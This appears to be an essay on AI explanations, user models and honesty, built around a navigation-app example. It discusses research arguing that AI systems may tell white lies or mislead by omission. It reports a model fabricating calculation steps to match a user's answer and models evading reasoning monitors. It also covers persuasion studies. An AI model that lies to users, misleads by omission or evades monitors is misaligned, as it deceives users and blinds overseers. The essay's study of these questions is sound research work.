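The shortest true explanation has three updates, because any crossing the app left out would still look faster than the ring road. Without the rule that updates must be true, one is enough. The app could also falsely say that the ring road takes ten minutes, but the driver would discover the lie on the way. The lie about the river road is much harder to discover, because a driver who believes it has no reason to go there.

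Computational difficulty offers little protection against lies, although Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a search for lies has far more models to consider, so telling the truth may be computationally easier. With ten real differences and forty statements the system could change, there are 1,024 truthful versions of the person's model and about a trillion unrestricted ones. But the search tries short explanations first, so it tests at most 41 models if a single false statement is enough, whereas finding a true explanation with three updates can take 176.

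### The case for white lies

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked what people think of such lies. In their rescue scenario, someone takes a roundabout path, and a teammate with an old map asks why. Rubble blocks the direct route in several places, so the true explanation has to list every blockage. The false explanation "The door on the left is blocked" accounts for the path in one sentence.

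They put this and two other scenarios to 147 online workers. In one of the other two, someone falsely reports that an area has already been searched, so that a teammate will go elsewhere. In the other, someone without a key blocks a teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door they can both use. Forty-nine participants imagined misleading a human, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot.

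Participants were split between approving and disapproving of the deception. The white lie was more popular than the false report, and about 60% approved of it when the teammate was a robot. Approval fell when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Overall ratings were almost the same whether a person or a robot misled the human, so participants seemed to care more about who was deceived than about who did the deceiving.

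The 50 people who judged the robot are the relevant group for human-AI interaction, and nobody had lied to them. They were also told that the lie helped the team, which would be in doubt in practice. In the blocked-path scenario, they had to judge whether the "untrue information" was acceptable, although nobody in that scenario had said anything. Their answers show that some people accept such deception in principle, but not that they would accept being deceived themselves.

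The argument for white lies is that they can save time when communication is limited and lives are at stake. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the system to a doctor, who knows more than the patient and has traditionally withheld some of that knowledge. Placebos are the best example, because they can relieve symptoms even though the doctor knows they have no clinical effect.

The comparison also supplies most of the objections, one of which is consent. In the British case of Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon was liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Another objection is what the philosopher Sissela Bok calls cumulative harm. Placebos depend on patients' trust in doctors, and widespread deception erodes that trust. People usually deal with an AI system many times, so they could lose trust in its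 explanations in the same way. The liar also has to be right about the consequences. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a robot may have a faulty sensor or overlook something, and that teammates may be much more critical of a lie that goes wrong than of an honest mistake.

A false belief also outlasts the plan it was meant to explain. The driver who thinks the river road is shut will stay away from the café on the near bank, and may warn others off too.

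Besides, the lie is often unnecessary. "There is no way across the river today" is true and just as short. The search can't find it only because it isn't on the app's list of statements. In a similar option in the survey, the explainer says that the two sides of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. This is true, although the explainer hadn't used it to choose the path. Only 15% of the people with a human teammate opposed this option, and support was even higher in the two groups with a robot. A system that can summarize several facts in one true sentence gains much less from lying.

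### True statements that mislead

*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. A minimal explanation can meet that standard and still leave someone with a false impression.

Suppose that only the bridge is closed and there is no tunnel. The ferry would get the driver to the hospital in 21 minutes, but the driver wrongly thinks it has stopped running. The app correctly reports that the bridge is closed, and the driver correctly concludes that the ring road is the best route. The explanation is also monotonic, because the ring road would still be fastest if the driver learned about the ferry. But the driver still thinks there is no alternative, and someone who hates motorways would want to know about a ferry that takes only a minute longer.

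Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, since they may rely on a person's false beliefs to stay short. This is too harsh as a general verdict, because every explanation leaves something out, and some details, such as the timing of the traffic lights, don't matter to the driver. An omission misleads when it leaves a person with a false belief that matters to their decision, and it is also deceptive if someone left the fact out to have that effect. If the app omits the ferry only because its algorithm counts updates, the driver is misled but not deceived. If the company earns a share of the ring-road tolls and has told the app never to mention ferries, the same explanation is deceptive.

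A useful test is whether the driver, on learning the missing fact afterwards, would have wanted to know it before choosing. A system with a good user model could apply this test itself and mention the ferry to drivers who dislike motorways. *Truthful AI* proposes another remedy, *truthfulness amplification*, which is asking a truthful system further questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading. Asking "Is there any other way across?" would be enough here, but the driver has to think of asking it and the system has to answer truthfully.

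What people are entitled to hear also depends on the relationship. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* notes that in negotiation the question is whether one side has invited the other's trust, and that the answer varies between cultures. A seller who doesn't reveal the lowest acceptable price hasn't necessarily deceived the buyer. Drivers are invited to rely on a navigation app, so its failure to mention the ferry is harder to excuse.

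Sometimes hiding information is the whole purpose. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, two of which are at factory A and two at factory B. A partner can tell which factory each loaded package came from, but a rival can't tell the packages apart. They score the truck's plan by

(deliveries the rival thinks possible − deliveries the partner thinks possible) ÷ (all possible deliveries − 1)

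There are six possible pairs of packages. If the truck loads both packages from A, the partner knows which pair it is and the rival can't rule out any, so the score is (6 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1. If it loads one from each factory, the partner is left with four possibilities and the score drops to 0.4. The calculation would still work if a designer put the customer in the rival's place.

### Which side should change?

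Reconciliation always moves M^H towards M^R. In one respect this is right, because M^H is the person's picture of the system. If an app's map shows a bridge as closed, a driver who thinks the map shows it as open is wrong about the app, even if the bridge is open.

The problem is that the app's statement "The bridge is closed" is a claim about the bridge, not about the app. "My map has shown the bridge as closed for the past hour" would correct M^H just as well. It would also remain true if the bridge had reopened, and a driver who had just seen cars crossing could tell where the app had gone wrong.

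Sreedharan and colleagues separate the two matters for situations where the person acts and the system only advises. They add a third model, M\*, which is what the system believes to be the true model of the task. The system explains its advice by telling the person what is in M\* but missing from their own model of the task. Because M\* is only the system's belief, it can be wrong in the same way as M^R.

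The algorithm by Chakraborti and colleagues has no step for the person to correct the system, and the wheelchair robot that Besch and colleagues built accepts corrections without checking them. A more careful system could treat what the person says as evidence. Suppose the app's data are old and it gives the bridge only a 20% chance of being open, which is odds of 1 to 4. The driver says that a friend has just driven across. If the driver would be nine times as likely to say this with the bridge open as with it closed, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. The bridge route takes 12 minutes if the bridge is open and 28 if the driver has to turn back, so it now takes about 17 minutes on average. That is faster than the ring road, so the app should change its plan.

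If the driver is only guessing, the remark might be 1.5 times as likely with the bridge open. The chance that it is open then rises to 27%, the average time is almost 24 minutes, and the app should keep its plan and say why. This method keeps a system from trusting old data over an eyewitness, or a careless remark over good data. But the system has to judge how reliable each person is, and it may know very little about them.

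When neither the driver nor the app can check whose forecast is right, for instance about how heavy traffic will be in half an hour, the app can look for a route that is acceptable under both forecasts. If there isn't one, it can show what each forecast implies and leave the choice to the driver.

Other disagreements are about priorities rather than facts. Suppose the app gives a route one penalty point per minute, plus ten for passing a school, while the driver would add only two for the school. The route past the school takes 12 minutes and the way round takes 15, so the app goes round, while the driver would go past the school. Once the driver learns about the ten points, the app's route is optimal in M^H and reconciliation has succeeded. The driver now understands the route but still doesn't want it. More explanation won't help, but a setting that lets drivers change the school penalty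 would. Designers may still want to set a minimum, because the children at the school have an interest too.

### When nobody can look up M^R

So far, a program could easily tell a true update from a false one by checking it against the file that contains the planner's model. This check would have caught the lie about the river road immediately. A language model has no such file. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and when a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation as it generates any other text. The explanation may be plausible without describing what produced the answer.

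Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths, one of which approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. The model may have had no access to its own method, so its explanation need not have been a lie.

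In another, more worrying test, they gave the model a calculation it couldn't do, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model worked backwards from the user's answer to find intermediate steps that would lead to it, and presented them as an ordinary calculation. A user who saw those steps would take them as independent confirmation of their own answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old, small model, but the problem remains in newer ones that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training can make the problem worse. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a research digest, models whose training data described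 how people monitor written reasoning later evaded such monitors.

### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own account by reading its activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to turn activations into English. They use two modified copies of the model. The first receives the activations **h** from one point in a text and writes a description of them. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces

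error = average of ‖**h** − rebuilt **h**‖²

If the second copy can rebuild the activations accurately, the description must have captured much of what was in them. Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The rebuilt activations account for 30–40% of the variation in the originals at that stage, and 60–80% after full training.

The method has revealed a mistaken user model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native speaker of the other language well before it began writing in that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The case clearly illustrates Kim and colleagues' warning that a model's picture of its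 user can affect its behaviour in unwanted ways.

The descriptions also show when a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, reports this in 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

To check whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude complete a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to fit. This is good evidence that what the descriptions capture affects the model's output, but not that they translate the activations completely or precisely.

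The descriptions can also contain false details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring points in the text is more likely to be true. Training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the activations, even if some details are false. The researchers also had no independent record of what the model "believed" to compare the descriptions with, so they could only check that the signs of test awareness varied as expected, for example by becoming rarer when they made the tests more realistic.

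Other tools include "activation oracles", which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes as language models trained to answer questions about activations, and the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on an improved version of the lens. *AI safety at the frontier* summarizes the lens's main finding as a small "workspace" of concepts that the model can put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning, separate from its more automatic processing. If that is right, a model may be able to describe some of its reasoning accurately, but not processes like the two-path addition.

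In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team was focusing on work with nearer-term uses in safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey considers translation into text more tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it, but the team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary defence. They can give someone grounds to doubt a model's explanation of itself, but they can't yet confirm an explanation the way a planner's file can.

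### Does modelling people make a system more persuasive?

An explanation can also change someone's mind because it suits them, whether or not it's accurate. A system that knows what a person believes and wants should be better at finding such explanations, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

In early experiments, researchers gave GPT-4 personal details about the people it was trying to persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or the model. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without the details, its advantage was not statistically significant. These results are mainly of historical interest because the model is old. They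 also provide little evidence about theory of mind, since a list of traits doesn't show what someone believes about the topic or why.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people. Personalizing the arguments added less than one percentage point to their effect. Training the models to persuade and prompting them to fill their replies with information did far more, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A system can therefore change people's beliefs, and misinform them, without having much information about them.

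*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tests the role of mental states more directly. A persuader had to decide which facts to reveal to get a target to choose a particular policy proposal. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, language models did well if they were told what it knew and valued, but worse than chance if they had to find out for themselves. With real people, the models were more persuasive than human persuaders in both conditions, so they evidently didn't need to work out what people believed to persuade them.

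This doesn't show that such knowledge would add nothing. Systems such as PUMA and Persona, which estimate a user's state of mind, may turn out to be more persuasive as a result. To settle the matter, researchers would need to have the same model argue from the same facts with and without an accurate estimate of each person's beliefs, which hasn't been done with either system. They would have to measure how far people's opinions moved and, separately, how many factual questions people could then answer correctly. If the estimate increased only the change in opinion, the system would have used its model of the person to persuade without informing.
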